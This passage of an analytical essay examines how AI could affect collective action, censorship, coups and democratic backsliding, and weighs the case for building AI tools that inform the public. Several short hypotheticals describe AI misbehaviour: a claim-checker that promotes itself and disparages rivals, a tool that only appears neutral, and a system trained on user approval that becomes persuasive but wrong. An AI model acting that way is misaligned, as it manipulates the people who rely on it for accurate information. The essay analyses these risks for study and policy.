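Two differences probably explain the contrast. One dissenter is hard to overlook in a group of five, and members of the Habermas Machine groups could object to a draft that ignored them, which people who contribute to a mass consultation usually can't do.

Tessler and colleagues propose dividing a large deliberation into stages. For example, 1,000 residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each group of ten tables, and finally for all ten groups together. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage and see where their view had dropped out. But an unusual view could be lost at any stage. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each of the three, it would reach the final statement 73% of the time. The proposal is still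 untested at this scale.

Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. A mediator can partly answer this objection by writing a statement of what the group still disputes. A regulator could find "members agree that prices may rise but disagree about whether that matters" more useful than a vague sentence everybody accepts.

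### Persuading everyone else

An assembly teaches only its members about the issue, and in a country of 50 million, even an assembly of 1,000 would include only one person in 50,000. If the companies persuade everyone else that the merger is harmless, ministers may find it easier to ignore the assembly than the public.

Proposals from citizens' assemblies have both passed and failed in referendums. An Irish assembly recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in 2018. In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 citizens proposed a new electoral system in 2004. About 58% of voters supported it the next year, but the government had required 60%. Neither vote shows how many people the assembly persuaded, because there was no similar electorate without an assembly for comparison.

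Lower costs could let many more people take part. Stanford University's online platform already runs video discussions with automated turn-taking, and Tessler and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which participants rated these about as highly as discussions with human moderators. But *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they already distrusted AI. An AI-facilitated assembly on a merger between AI companies could lose many of the people most likely to object, and balancing the members by age and region wouldn't correct for this. Organisers could offer human-moderated groups to anyone who preferred them, though this would cost more.

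## Keeping it possible for people to act together

Suppose an assembly's report reaches everybody, and most of the country opposes the merger in Hadshar's story. The companies may still merge. An engineer at one of them might join a strike if 500 colleagues did, but not if she would be alone and easy to dismiss. If the other 500 feel the same but none of them knows that the others do, they will all go to work.

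Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, calls this a coordination problem, because each person wants to take part only if others do. A message that reaches everyone can solve the problem only if it also becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that they know it, and so on. In Chwe's example, two colleagues are separated on a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to them both to come for a drink. Each would like to go, but only with the other. If one hears the shout but can't see whether the other did, he stays on the bus. He may stay even if he sees her look up, because she may not know that he heard it too.

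People rarely work through many of these layers. At a rally or during a popular broadcast they don't need to, because they can see or assume that everyone else is getting the same message. If a union emails 500 engineers to say that most of them oppose the merger, each one learns the fact but can't tell who else opened the email. If the union announces it at a meeting, they can see one another hear it. An honest AI adviser is more like the email, because it tells each person the truth separately.

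### How a small change can stop a crowd

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gave the problem a simple mathematical form. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before that person does. Someone who cares a great deal or has little to lose has a low threshold. Teachers without tenure probably have a higher threshold for striking than tenured teachers.

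Imagine 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will act alone, one has a threshold of 1, one has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person acts, which is enough for the second. Two people are enough for the third, and eventually all 100 join. Now remove the person with threshold 1 and put in another with threshold 2. The first person still acts, but nobody is willing to be second, so only one person ever does. The general rule is:

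r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Here r(t) is the share of people acting in round t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when another round would add nobody. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other, even though the two crowds are almost identical. It is therefore risky to conclude from a lack of protest that people are content.

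The crowd with the gap could still act. If all 100 people joined at once, even the person whose threshold is 99 would see 99 others, and nobody would have a reason to leave. The gap stops them only because each person waits for enough others to join first.

Interference can create such gaps without changing anyone's opinion. The table uses an invented crowd that is more easily prompted to act, with two people at each threshold from 0 to 49.

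| Interference | Result |
|---|---|
| None | All 100 act, five rounds after the first two people |
| A censor hides half of those who join | All 100 act, but it takes 49 more rounds |
| A censor hides 60% of those who join | Only 2 act |
| Two fake opponents each cancel out one supporter in people's minds | Only 2 act |
| People are split into pairs and see only their partner | Between 2 and 4 act |

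A survey of attitudes to the merger would give the same result in all five cases. The second row also shows that a censor may only need to cause a delay, since 49 rounds could give the police time to arrive.

The model doesn't explain where thresholds come from. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, argues that commentators stretched it much too far when they used it to explain the Arab Spring. The model also assumes that people become more willing to act as others join, and the evidence on that is mixed. The day before a 2016 protest march in Hong Kong, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students how many of their fellow students planned to go. Those who learned that more students planned to go than they had thought became less likely to go, perhaps because they felt less needed. Felipe González found the opposite among Chilean pupils in 2011, who were more likely to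 skip school on protest days when others in their network did. Expecting others to join probably matters most when acting alone is dangerous, and the Hong Kong march was a legal, yearly event.

### Coups and censorship

The research that Hadshar draws on treats coups as coordination games, in which officers try to do what they expect other officers to do, because guessing wrong is very dangerous. In *Seizing Power*, Singh used data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He found a strong correlation between success and the plotters' ability to appear in control and certain to win. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their own politics had little to do with which side they took. Plotters who seize a radio station therefore do better to announce that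 they have already won than to argue for their cause.

Public opinion may be a poor guide to whether a coup will happen. The reviewer in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* once argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because polls showed most citizens rejected military rule, but later admitted that this reasoning was wrong.

The correlation doesn't prove that appearances decide coups, since plotters may look like winners because they are stronger. The Soviet coup of 1991 is better evidence. According to Singh, the plotters had more force, but Boris Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that troops were deserting the coup. The plotters lost confidence in their own soldiers and cancelled an attack on parliament.

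Orbach accepts the general theory but thinks it leaves too much out. Seven of the eight coups that Singh studied closely were in Ghana. In Germany in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers wouldn't follow the plotters while Hitler was alive, and in Japan in 1936 the emperor's explicit order doomed a revolt that some senior officers had supported. Beliefs about who deserves obedience can determine what soldiers expect of one another. The Turkish plotters of 2016 seized a major television station and broadcast from it, as Singh would have advised, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

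China's censors seem to have worried more about coordination than criticism. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011 before the censors could remove them, then kept checking which ones had disappeared. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Even scathing criticism of the state didn't make a post more likely to disappear. The censors were much more likely to remove posts about events that could bring people together, such as protests, whether the posts supported the government or attacked it. For example, censorship rose sharply after the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, but barely changed when rumours about the one-child policy set off a burst of posts, many of them hostile to the policy,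 according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* (2013).

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, found that many of the posts in this study appeared during official consultations, when the government was asking for criticism. Counting them could make the censors look more tolerant of uninvited criticism than they were, so Gueorguiev and Malesky favour a more cautious version of the claim. *Dilemma of criticism* also cites research finding that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Collective action was probably the censors' main concern, but not their only one.

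They didn't fully prevent it, either. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, used 13.2 billion microblog posts to measure how much people in different cities communicated between 2009 and 2017. They found that social media had a sizeable effect on how far protests and strikes spread, including from one cause to another. An earlier version of the paper described this effect as short-lived and attributed it mainly to emotion and to people taking cues from events elsewhere, with little sign of explicit planning. That fits the idea that seeing others act can be enough to prompt people to act.

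Farrell and Schneier (2018), in *Information Attacks on Democracies*, offer a theory of why the same propaganda can stabilize an autocracy and weaken a democracy. They distinguish common political knowledge, which people broadly agree on, from contested political knowledge, which people dispute. A democracy needs people to disagree about policy but agree about how elections work, who the parties are and who won. An autocracy needs everyone to know who is in charge, but benefits if nobody knows how much support an opposition would have. Tunisia's government, for example, made citizens support it in public, so they couldn't tell how many others hated it. Facebook later made that easier to find out.

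An attacker can damage a democracy by making people unsure who won an election or which political groups are real. In *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018), Farrell and Schneier say that "flooding" public debate can have this effect. Their theory explains a pattern, but they don't measure how much harm any particular campaign did.

### South Korea's martial law attempt

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on live television, and armed troops and police blockaded South Korea's National Assembly. The constitution lets a majority of the assembly revoke martial law, but members had to get inside to vote. They voted to revoke it at 01:01, about two and a half hours after the declaration, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*. The cabinet lifted martial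 law a few hours later. Courts have since convicted Yoon of several crimes. The Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence in July 2026, when he was also appealing a life sentence for rebellion (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*).

Some 4,000 people went to the assembly that night and shouted at the police to let the lawmakers in. One office worker said she had been "somewhat scared at home" but that when she got there "there was nothing to fear" (The Korea Times, *Behind Korea's vibrant protest culture*, 2024). Others would probably have gone even if no one else had. A veteran activist quoted in New Lines Magazine's *How memories of struggle spurred the defense of South Korea's democracy* went because he was sure he would be arrested anyway. When he arrived around midnight, more than a thousand people were already there.

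People learned where to go from live video. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, streamed for nearly 23 minutes on his way to the assembly and asked citizens to come and help lawmakers get in, according to ABC News' *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance*. More than 2.38 million people watched live, The Korea Times reported, while citizens and parliamentary aides broadcast pictures of the helicopters and soldiers. Livestreams create common knowledge well because viewers can read one another's comments. *How livestreaming helped save South Korean democracy* argues that Lee's video brought people onto the streets. Its evidence comes mainly from comments on the video, some of them from people who regretted that they could only watch, so it can't show how many of the 4,000 came because of the video.

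Phones and the internet kept working. Some online communities and news comment sections run by Naver, a large web portal, failed that night, and people suspected censorship. Naver blamed overloaded servers and said it had received no orders from the government, according to The Korea Times' *Martial law sparks 'digital exodus' amid communication fears* (2024). The science ministry also denied making any such request, and the main telecoms companies said their networks had run normally. Almost anyone could reach almost anyone else through KakaoTalk, a messaging app with nearly 49 million users in a country of 51 million.

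*How South Korea's Democracy Saved Itself* (Draudt-Véjares, 2024) argues that older networks mattered too. Unions, students and civic groups had built ties while resisting the twentieth-century military dictatorships, and schools teach that history. Within hours, a confederation representing 1.2 million workers called a general strike. Chwe notes that shared history can create common knowledge. Many South Koreans remembered what martial law had meant in the 1980s and could expect others to remember it too.

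Yoon planned to close some of these channels. He gave his interior minister, Lee Sang-min, a timetable that listed the assembly at 22:00, the opposition party's headquarters and the election commission at 23:00, and media companies at midnight, with instructions to cut off their electricity and water. An appeal court found in May 2026 that Lee had passed the order on to the fire service, and it raised his sentence from seven years to nine. The cuts never happened. Asia Business Daily's *Media Power and Water Cutoff" Former Minister Lee Sangmin Sentenced* reports that the court attributed this to the late declaration, an assembly vote that came sooner than expected, and fire service heads who knew the order was illegal and relayed it only indirectly. The judge at the first trial said that force against critical media "weakens public opposition to the insurrection", according to GDN Online.

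People in this case coordinated quickly over open channels, but the case can't establish which channel they needed most or what would have happened if the troops had used more force to keep the lawmakers out.

### What AI might change

Almost none of this evidence concerns AI. Singh's data end in 2000, the Chinese posts date from 2017 or earlier, and the accounts of the night in Seoul don't describe AI playing a role. Any claims about AI and collective action are therefore extrapolations, some more reliable than others.

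AI will probably make censorship cheaper. King and colleagues found that Chinese censors mostly read posts by hand, and that a single website might employ up to 1,000 of them. Language models can now do much of that reading. Convincing fakes could also hinder collective action in the first minutes of a crisis. Draudt-Véjares reports that many South Koreans thought the declaration of martial law was fake. A false video of an empty square or of lawmakers surrendering might have kept people at home.

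The claim that AI would remove reluctant officials from the chain of command is more speculative. The fire service chiefs softened an illegal order that an automated system controlling a building's power supply might have carried out, depending on its design and who could override it.

### Trusted institutions and public polls

When every political camp trusts a broadcaster or election commission, people who learn a fact from it can assume that their opponents accept it too. Farrell and Schneier recommend strengthening public confidence in such institutions, making political funding more transparent, and treating attacks by insiders as seriously as attacks by foreigners. In *Defending Democratic Mechanisms and Institutions against Disinformation Attacks*, they add that a security measure can affect what people believe about the system it protects. For example, an election commission that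 announces an emergency repair to its counting software might make the count more secure but lead people to doubt the result. It could prevent some of that doubt by publishing the count from every polling station, so that rival parties can add up the totals themselves.

History shows that these institutions matter, but it doesn't test ways to make people trust them. Plotters value them too, which is why they storm radio stations and why the South Korean timetable included the election commission. Several independent broadcasters make a takeover harder, as in Turkey. But if each camp watches only its own channel, people can't learn from any broadcast what the other side knows.

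Polls can reveal support that people hide from one another. In an experiment in Saudi Arabia, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most young married men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers told some of them the true figure, those men became more willing to help their wives look for work. Months later, their wives were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home and been interviewed for one.

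Helping a wife find a job is much less risky than defying a government. The Hong Kong experiment also suggests that news of wide support can encourage people to stay at home. For the merger, a pollster could ask employees how many colleagues would have to strike before they would join. If 60% would strike as long as half did, publishing that figure might be enough to start a strike. A poll that found little support would discourage a strike, but employees would at least be right to expect that few others would join.

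A government could use the same poll to find out which towns or workplaces to watch, so pollsters would have to withhold detailed results. The government could also publish a fake poll to make its own victory look inevitable, much as plotters do over the radio. People would need a reason to trust the pollster, such as rival parties inspecting the sample and raw data.

### Messages that survive a shutdown

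End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Some apps also pass messages directly between nearby phones by Bluetooth, so they can work when a government has shut down the network. Protesters in Hong Kong and elsewhere adopted one such app, Bridgefy, but in 2020 Martin Albrecht and colleagues tested it and found that attackers could read messages and track users. An app that only seems private may be worse than no app, because people will take risks they would otherwise avoid.

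People also need to have the app installed before the emergency. Telegram rose from its usual 50th place to third among free apps in South Korea the day after the declaration, The Korea Times reported, but nobody could have downloaded it during a full shutdown.

Getting around a block or encrypting messages doesn't stop a government from joining the conversation by posing as an ally. Iran blocks Twitter, but people reach it through virtual private networks, and the hashtag #MahsaAmini had appeared in more than 500 million tweets by December 2022. *It is not all automated and false* (2026) argues that the regime therefore developed deception operations to corrupt online protest from within, and that research focused on bots and false claims misses much of this.

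Secrecy also conflicts with common knowledge. Open posts let strangers see how many others agree, but the police can see it too. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, found millions of posts about protests on one Chinese platform and showed that they helped predict events, so leaving them up may have been useful for surveillance. Private chats are safer, which would also help officers planning a coup, and they reach fewer people. They work best in close-knit groups, where, as Chwe explains, news spreads slowly but people are more likely to know what their friends know.

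### Pledges that take effect together

A conditional pledge removes the danger of going first. Each engineer could promise to strike if, for example, at least 300 colleagues sign the same pledge by a set date. A trusted third party would keep the names secret until enough people had signed, then reveal them all at once, which would also create common knowledge. In Granovetter's crowd with the gap, where nobody was willing to be second, everyone could safely sign a pledge that takes effect at 100 signatures.

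But signing a pledge is easier than acting on it. The Free State Project asked libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 people had signed up. It reached that number in 2016, but six years later most of the signers hadn't moved. A one-day strike requires much less of people, though they may lose their jobs for taking part.

The companies could also sabotage a pledge. If they added 100 fake signers to 200 real ones, the pledge would take effect with too few strikers and expose them all. The third party could prevent this by checking that signers work at the companies, but it would then hold a list of would-be strikers that the companies would want. Cryptography can keep the names unreadable until enough people have signed. These measures don't limit pledges to good causes. A group of officers could use one to plan a coup, since fear of acting alone holds them back too.

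### AI tools for finding allies and making deals

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes three AI tools for coordination. One would introduce people who could help each other, perhaps before they thought of looking. Another would quickly show a group where its members agree and disagree, and help them reach a decision that everyone can accept. The third would negotiate for each party through a neutral system that can see confidential information.

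Opponents of the merger might need all three. For example, a union might want a jobs guarantee, a consumer group a price cap, and small AI companies access to computing power. Each would give up part of its demand to win the others' support, but none wants to admit how much. If they all gave their limits to a neutral system, it could propose a joint demand without revealing those limits.

These are design sketches, and Forethought reports no tests of them. The closest evidence is probably the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, in which an AI facilitator helped groups of three pool what they knew. The members had already met, shared a goal and had nothing to fear from talking to one another, so the experiment provides little evidence about finding allies under threat.

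Matching tools would work just as well for plotters looking for sympathetic officers, or for companies looking for partners in a price-fixing cartel. The tools would also need data on who opposes what and how far each person would go, which is the information a censor most wants. In Hadshar's story most people use AI systems from the two merging companies, so an engineer looking for allies might be describing her plans to her employer's software. A provider with no stake in the merger would be safer, but a government could still demand its records. Keeping the data on users' own devices would leave the provider with less to hand over.

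## The case for and against investing in these defences

Nobody has built most of the tools in Forethought's sketches, and few people are trying to. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations working on AI-enabled power concentration, and even fewer working on it full time. Those figures include people working on coups and extreme wealth as well as epistemic interference, so the number working mainly on interference is presumably smaller.

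In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants, a $4 million programme, though more money was available privately. The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* appears to describe the same programme. The institute has since chosen 13 projects, ranging from technical work to investigative journalism. If it spent the full $4 million, the average grant was about $300,000. Training xAI's Grok 4 cost an estimated $480 million, 120 times the size of the whole programme.

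Other funders support tools for better reasoning without focusing on who holds power. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered people $25,000 to $50,000 each for 12 weeks of work on pilot projects in 2025. One winner listed in the Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* is building a social media labeller that shows when a claim differs from its source. This is a small version of the claim-tracing tool Forethought proposed.

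Research on misinformation is a far larger field than the one devoted to these defences. The UK government's 2026 review found 116 earlier reviews of countermeasures alone. Researchers who study misinformation or persuasion ran most of the controlled experiments on these defences, while the smaller field has mainly produced essays, designs and prototypes. Whether the subject is neglected therefore depends on the research question. There are already hundreds of survey experiments on false headlines, but a trial of whether journalists with better AI tools expose more abuses of power might be the first.

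### A deliberately one-sided case

Hadshar argued for more of this work in April 2026, in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*. She wrote the note in half an hour, after hearing doubts from Ben Stewart and John Bridge, and left the case against for others to make. When a reader complained that she hadn't defined "epistemic intervention", she replied that she meant the tools in Forethought's design sketches. Her case therefore covers tools such as claim tracing, forecasting and automated investigation, but not disclosure laws, labels or citizens' assemblies.

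She expects control of information to matter again because it has played a significant part in coups and in democratic backsliding, in which leaders gradually weaken a democracy from within. She thinks it will matter more with AI, which could raise public understanding well above anything seen before.

She then asks what an aspiring autocrat needs from other people. *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries* (Riedl, McCoy and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways democracies decline. The table gives Hadshar's examples of these and her view of whether people who understood their own interests could block each one.

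| Pathway | How it works | Examples | Could an informed public block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative capture | A strong ruling party passes laws that entrench it | India, Turkey, Hungary | Usually, because the party needs a majority |
| Plebiscitary override | A populist leader asks voters for new powers | Venezuela | Usually, because the leader needs a majority |
| Executive power grab | A leader acts alone while the opposition and institutions are weak | Tunisia, Brazil | Not always, because a very powerful leader can ignore public opinion |
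| Elite collusion | Powerful groups cooperate where parties and civil society are weak | Indonesia, Guatemala | Not always, because the deal doesn't depend on votes |

Courts and legislatures also respond to public opinion. For example, Congress would be more likely to increase its own funding if voters understood that a better-funded Congress would protect them.

Hadshar also argues that while some tools work only if most people trust and use them, automated investigation could help even if only journalists had it. Developers can start at once: "You don't need legislation, you can just go and build stuff." Hadshar expects the tools to fail for different reasons than government policy or AI companies' own rules, so having both is safer.

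Suppose a disclosure law has a 40% chance of working and a set of tools has a 30% chance. If the chances are independent, at least one of them works 58% of the time. If the tools work only when the law does, the figure stays at 40%. The real figure is probably in between, because automated investigation is more useful when a law forces companies to publish records. Most tools would also run on models that the companies could withdraw. It may be possible to build a tool without legislation, but getting it to people often requires somebody's permission. Community Notes, for example, reached a mass audience because the owner of a platform wanted it to.

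Her condition that everyone "correctly understands their own interests" is also very demanding. The best-tested defences correct a single belief or weaken the effect of one persuasive conversation, and none has come close to helping a whole electorate understand its long-term interests.

Better information might help most with legislative capture, which is hard to recognise. Riedl points out in ZME Science's *This is how autocrats quietly take over* that leaders who pass their agenda as law never break the law, so legislators, journalists and the public may not agree that anything is wrong. People already react to more obvious abuses, and *Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding* (2025) reports that widespread attacks on civil liberties are the most likely to cause mass protest. But a leader who meets resistance in one place may try another, such as a referendum instead of the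 legislature.

### Which institutions fall first

Hadshar supports her historical claim with research by Boese and others, which she says found that freedom of expression and civil society are usually lost first. In a footnote she admits that other scholars say they are lost later.

Vanessa Boese co-wrote one of the papers that disagree with her. *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) studied 69 periods between 1900 and 2021 in which a democracy became substantially less democratic. Oversight by courts and legislatures tended to decline first, then the media and civil society, and finally elections. The researchers had expected the media and civil society to suffer first. *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025) found the same order in an updated set of 63 periods.

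The opposite view comes from the same data source, the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which has thousands of experts rate countries' institutions. Its *Democracy Report 2026* describes freedom of expression as "often the first 'domino' to fall". CIMA, an organisation that supports independent media, used V-Dem's data and also found that the media are often the first target.

The disagreement arises partly because the analyses count different things. V-Dem reports that government censorship of the media worsened in 44 countries between 2015 and 2025, while the legislature's ability to investigate worsened in 31. Those figures show that worsening censorship is more common, but they don't show that it comes earlier. They also include places such as Myanmar and Hong Kong, whereas Sato and colleagues studied only declines that began in democracies.

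The method that Sato and colleagues used can make a rating look as if it fell first when it was only lower all along. It compares 31 ratings in pairs, most of them on a scale from 0 to 4. If press freedom is rated above judicial oversight in most stages of the declines, for example, the method treats oversight as having fallen first. It therefore works only if a 3 for courts means the same as a 3 for the press.

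Hadshar's argument holds either way, since controlling information can be important without coming first. But the order affects who should get the tools. If leaders usually weaken oversight first, a tool that helps journalists or opposition legislators notice an attack on the courts could be more useful than one that detects censorship. The findings are mixed for a country like the United States. The media and civil society declined earlier in the sequence in countries with long experience of democracy than in newer democracies, but since 1994 they have declined later in the sequence than they did before.

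None of this shows that controlling information caused a democracy to fail. A better test would compare how well voters understood what their leaders were doing in attempts that succeeded and in attempts that failed. V-Dem measures censorship and civic engagement, but voters' understanding isn't among the 31 ratings in the Sato analysis. The comparison would also be lopsided, because democracy survived in only 7 of the 69 episodes.

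### Whether public opposition would still matter

Public understanding is of little use if those in power can safely ignore the public. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a government can't easily cancel an election today because the consequences would be so harmful. Once AI does most jobs, people won't have any work to withhold, and an automated army won't have soldiers who might refuse an order. "Maybe people would be upset," Hadshar said, "but why would that matter?" Governments that depend on taxing their citizens also have a financial reason to keep them healthy and productive, which they would lose if AI companies supplied most of their revenue.

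She replies that people ought to anticipate this and organise while they still have leverage. Their leverage may even grow for a while, because manual work could become more valuable if AI replaces office work first. If she is right, better public understanding would help a lot in the next few years and much less later.

How soon that happens depends on how much governments still need their citizens. Official statistics already show how much of a country's income goes to workers and how much tax comes from wages. It is harder to track how far armies and police forces still depend on people. 80,000 Hours cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that gave a 30% chance of a G20 country fielding a fully autonomous lethal weapon system by 2030, but a country could field one such system and still rely heavily on soldiers.

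Money could matter more than information even before then. Experts who spoke to 80,000 Hours disagreed about whether power grabs, economic forces or epistemic interference was the most important danger. The world spends roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, about half of everything it produces. Companies that captured much of that spending could afford to get their way without confusing the public.

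In one of Hadshar's scenarios, Americans without jobs vote for whichever candidate offers the best state payments, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. The voters may be right about who will pay them most, but they fail to demand checks on power that they will need later. A tool that traces claims to their sources wouldn't correct that mistake.

Hadshar's answer is partly that economic changes deserve less focus because they may take a long time and are hard to influence now. Researchers could help settle the argument by studying decisions where AI companies and most of the public wanted different things. If the public won more often on issues it understood well, that would suggest that public understanding can offset some of the influence of companies' money. No study of AI policy appears to have tried this yet.

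### Adoption and the size of the threat

Hadshar accepts that it is hard to get people to use the tools, but argues that a few well-placed users are sometimes enough. The study of American towns that lost a newspaper supports her, since a paper seems to have kept borrowing costs down whether or not most residents read its budget coverage. But a few users are enough only if other people believe them. A journalist with a good investigation tool may find proof of a secret merger plan and still fail to convince readers who distrust her paper. If only a small elite has the tools, it can also use them against everyone else, and Hadshar acknowledges this danger for forecasting.

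A funder could test whether narrow adoption helps by giving an investigation tool to 20 of 40 newsrooms, chosen at random, and recording what each group uncovers in a year and whether any official acts on it. Nobody seems to be running such a trial, although $4 million would probably pay for one.

Qureshi and other sceptics also doubt that the threat is as large as people fear. Some evidence supports them, since researchers detected no effect on opinion from Russia's fake Twitter accounts in 2016 or from eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot. Fears of hidden manipulation therefore look exaggerated for now, but open persuasion by AI has proved strong.

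Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme power concentration if AI never got better than it was then. Her case is a forecast, so small effects today can neither support nor refute it. She expects AI to make everyone better informed than they would be without it, but to help the powerful most.

Researchers are already measuring how persuasive successive AI models are, but that covers only part of the forecast. A more direct measure would be to survey the public, journalists and legislators each year about what leading AI companies are doing, and compare their answers with what later comes out. A growing gap would support Hadshar, and a stable or shrinking one would support the sceptics. No such survey seems to exist.

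### Whether the work could backfire

Warning people about a danger can make it worse. 80,000 Hours worries that publicity could give ideas to people who want power, and could prompt those who stand to gain to organise against safeguards. Rivals who each suspect the other of planning to seize power might also try to seize it first. Even a successful safeguard can move the danger elsewhere. For example, stricter government oversight might stop an AI company from taking over but make it easier for officials to do so.

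It calls the area "a bit of a minefield" and advises most people, for now, to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. It also recommends less hostile language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", and prefers work that is hard to misuse. A transparency rule or an audit, for example, helps a would-be dictator less than a detailed account of how a takeover might succeed.

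This caution is in tension with the aim of keeping the public informed, because people can't resist a method they have never heard of. The extra risk from publishing is probably small where the method is obvious to anyone with the money to try it. That is hard to check, since a person who had used such research to gain power would have good reason to hide it. Misuse of a tool is easier to study. Before releasing a forecasting system, its developers could ask one team to use it to plan the merging companies' lobbying and another to use it to expose that lobbying, then see which team it helped more.

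A more basic objection is that some concentration of power might make AI safer, because a developer without competitors has less reason to cut corners. 80,000 Hours replies that the struggle to become that developer could push everyone to take greater risks, and that there are other ways to manage the danger. It doesn't think anyone can yet say which effect would be larger.

### What to build now and what to leave until later

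Even people who share Hadshar's concern might choose to wait until tools are easier to build. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that AI models weren't good enough at first. Many useful tools could now work with existing models, but nobody has put in the effort to develop them. The paper argues that as AI takes over more of that development, anyone willing to spend enough on computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly.

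Computing power will still cost money, and people will still need reasons to trust a tool and start using it. It will also remain difficult to tell whether some tools are right. Developers can check a forecast against events, but they have no similar test for whether an explanation made a problem clearer or was merely satisfying to read. A developer who trained a system on what users found helpful might therefore end up with one that is persuasive but wrong.

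Forethought therefore recommends starting on things that AI won't speed up much. It takes human time to collect many people's judgments about what a wise decision looks like, and to record how researchers argue through a problem. Someone also has to persuade AI companies, philanthropists or governments to pay for the computing power. Small organisations with good incentives could publish evaluations of other people's tools, which costs less than building tools themselves.

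In an invented example, a claim-tracing tool would take one year and $2 million to build today, or one month and $100,000 in two years' time. In either case, the public would need three years to learn to trust it. Starting now would produce a trusted tool after four years, while waiting would save $1.9 million but take about five years and one month. The saving would justify the delay if nothing important happened during those extra 13 months, but waiting would be a terrible mistake if the merger took place then.

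Waiting would be riskier still if the first tools are hard to replace. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* argues that the order in which people build and adopt tools could determine whether public understanding enters a cycle of improvement or decline. A mediocre claim-checker might win people's trust early, then recommend itself and disparage its rivals. A propagandist could build one that only appears neutral. This is harder while building such a tool takes editorial judgment and expert knowledge, which Forethought thinks responsible groups tend to have more of. That advantage will shrink once computing power is enough to build one.

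Both arguments include the claim that trust is slow to build and may be hard to shift, but they lead to different conclusions about whether to release imperfect tools early. Forethought mostly favours early release because some tool will come first anyway, and if people who worry about lock-in hold back, it will come from people who don't. That reasoning is more convincing for claim-checkers than for forecasting tools. Forecasters' records are easy to compare, so a better forecaster that arrives late can still win users. But most people can't tell which of two claim-checkers is more accurate, so the one they already use has a large advantage unless outsiders can audit both.

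There is little direct evidence of lock-in. One example is that X users who had followed activists because of the algorithmic feed kept following them after leaving it. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in*, a piece of speculative fiction, asks whether AI systems that defend bad beliefs could outmatch those that offer good ones. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, a corrective conversation undid the effect of GPT-4o's arguments for a conspiracy theory. The false beliefs were therefore not locked in, but participants had held them for only minutes.

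The most important unknown is how often people abandon an AI tool they trust for one with a better record. AI companies can see when their customers leave, but they haven't published figures that would show this. An outside team could give volunteers a mediocre claim-checker for one, three or six months, then show them a more accurate one along with both tools' records. If trust keeps people from switching to better tools, the volunteers who used the first tool longest should be the least willing to switch.
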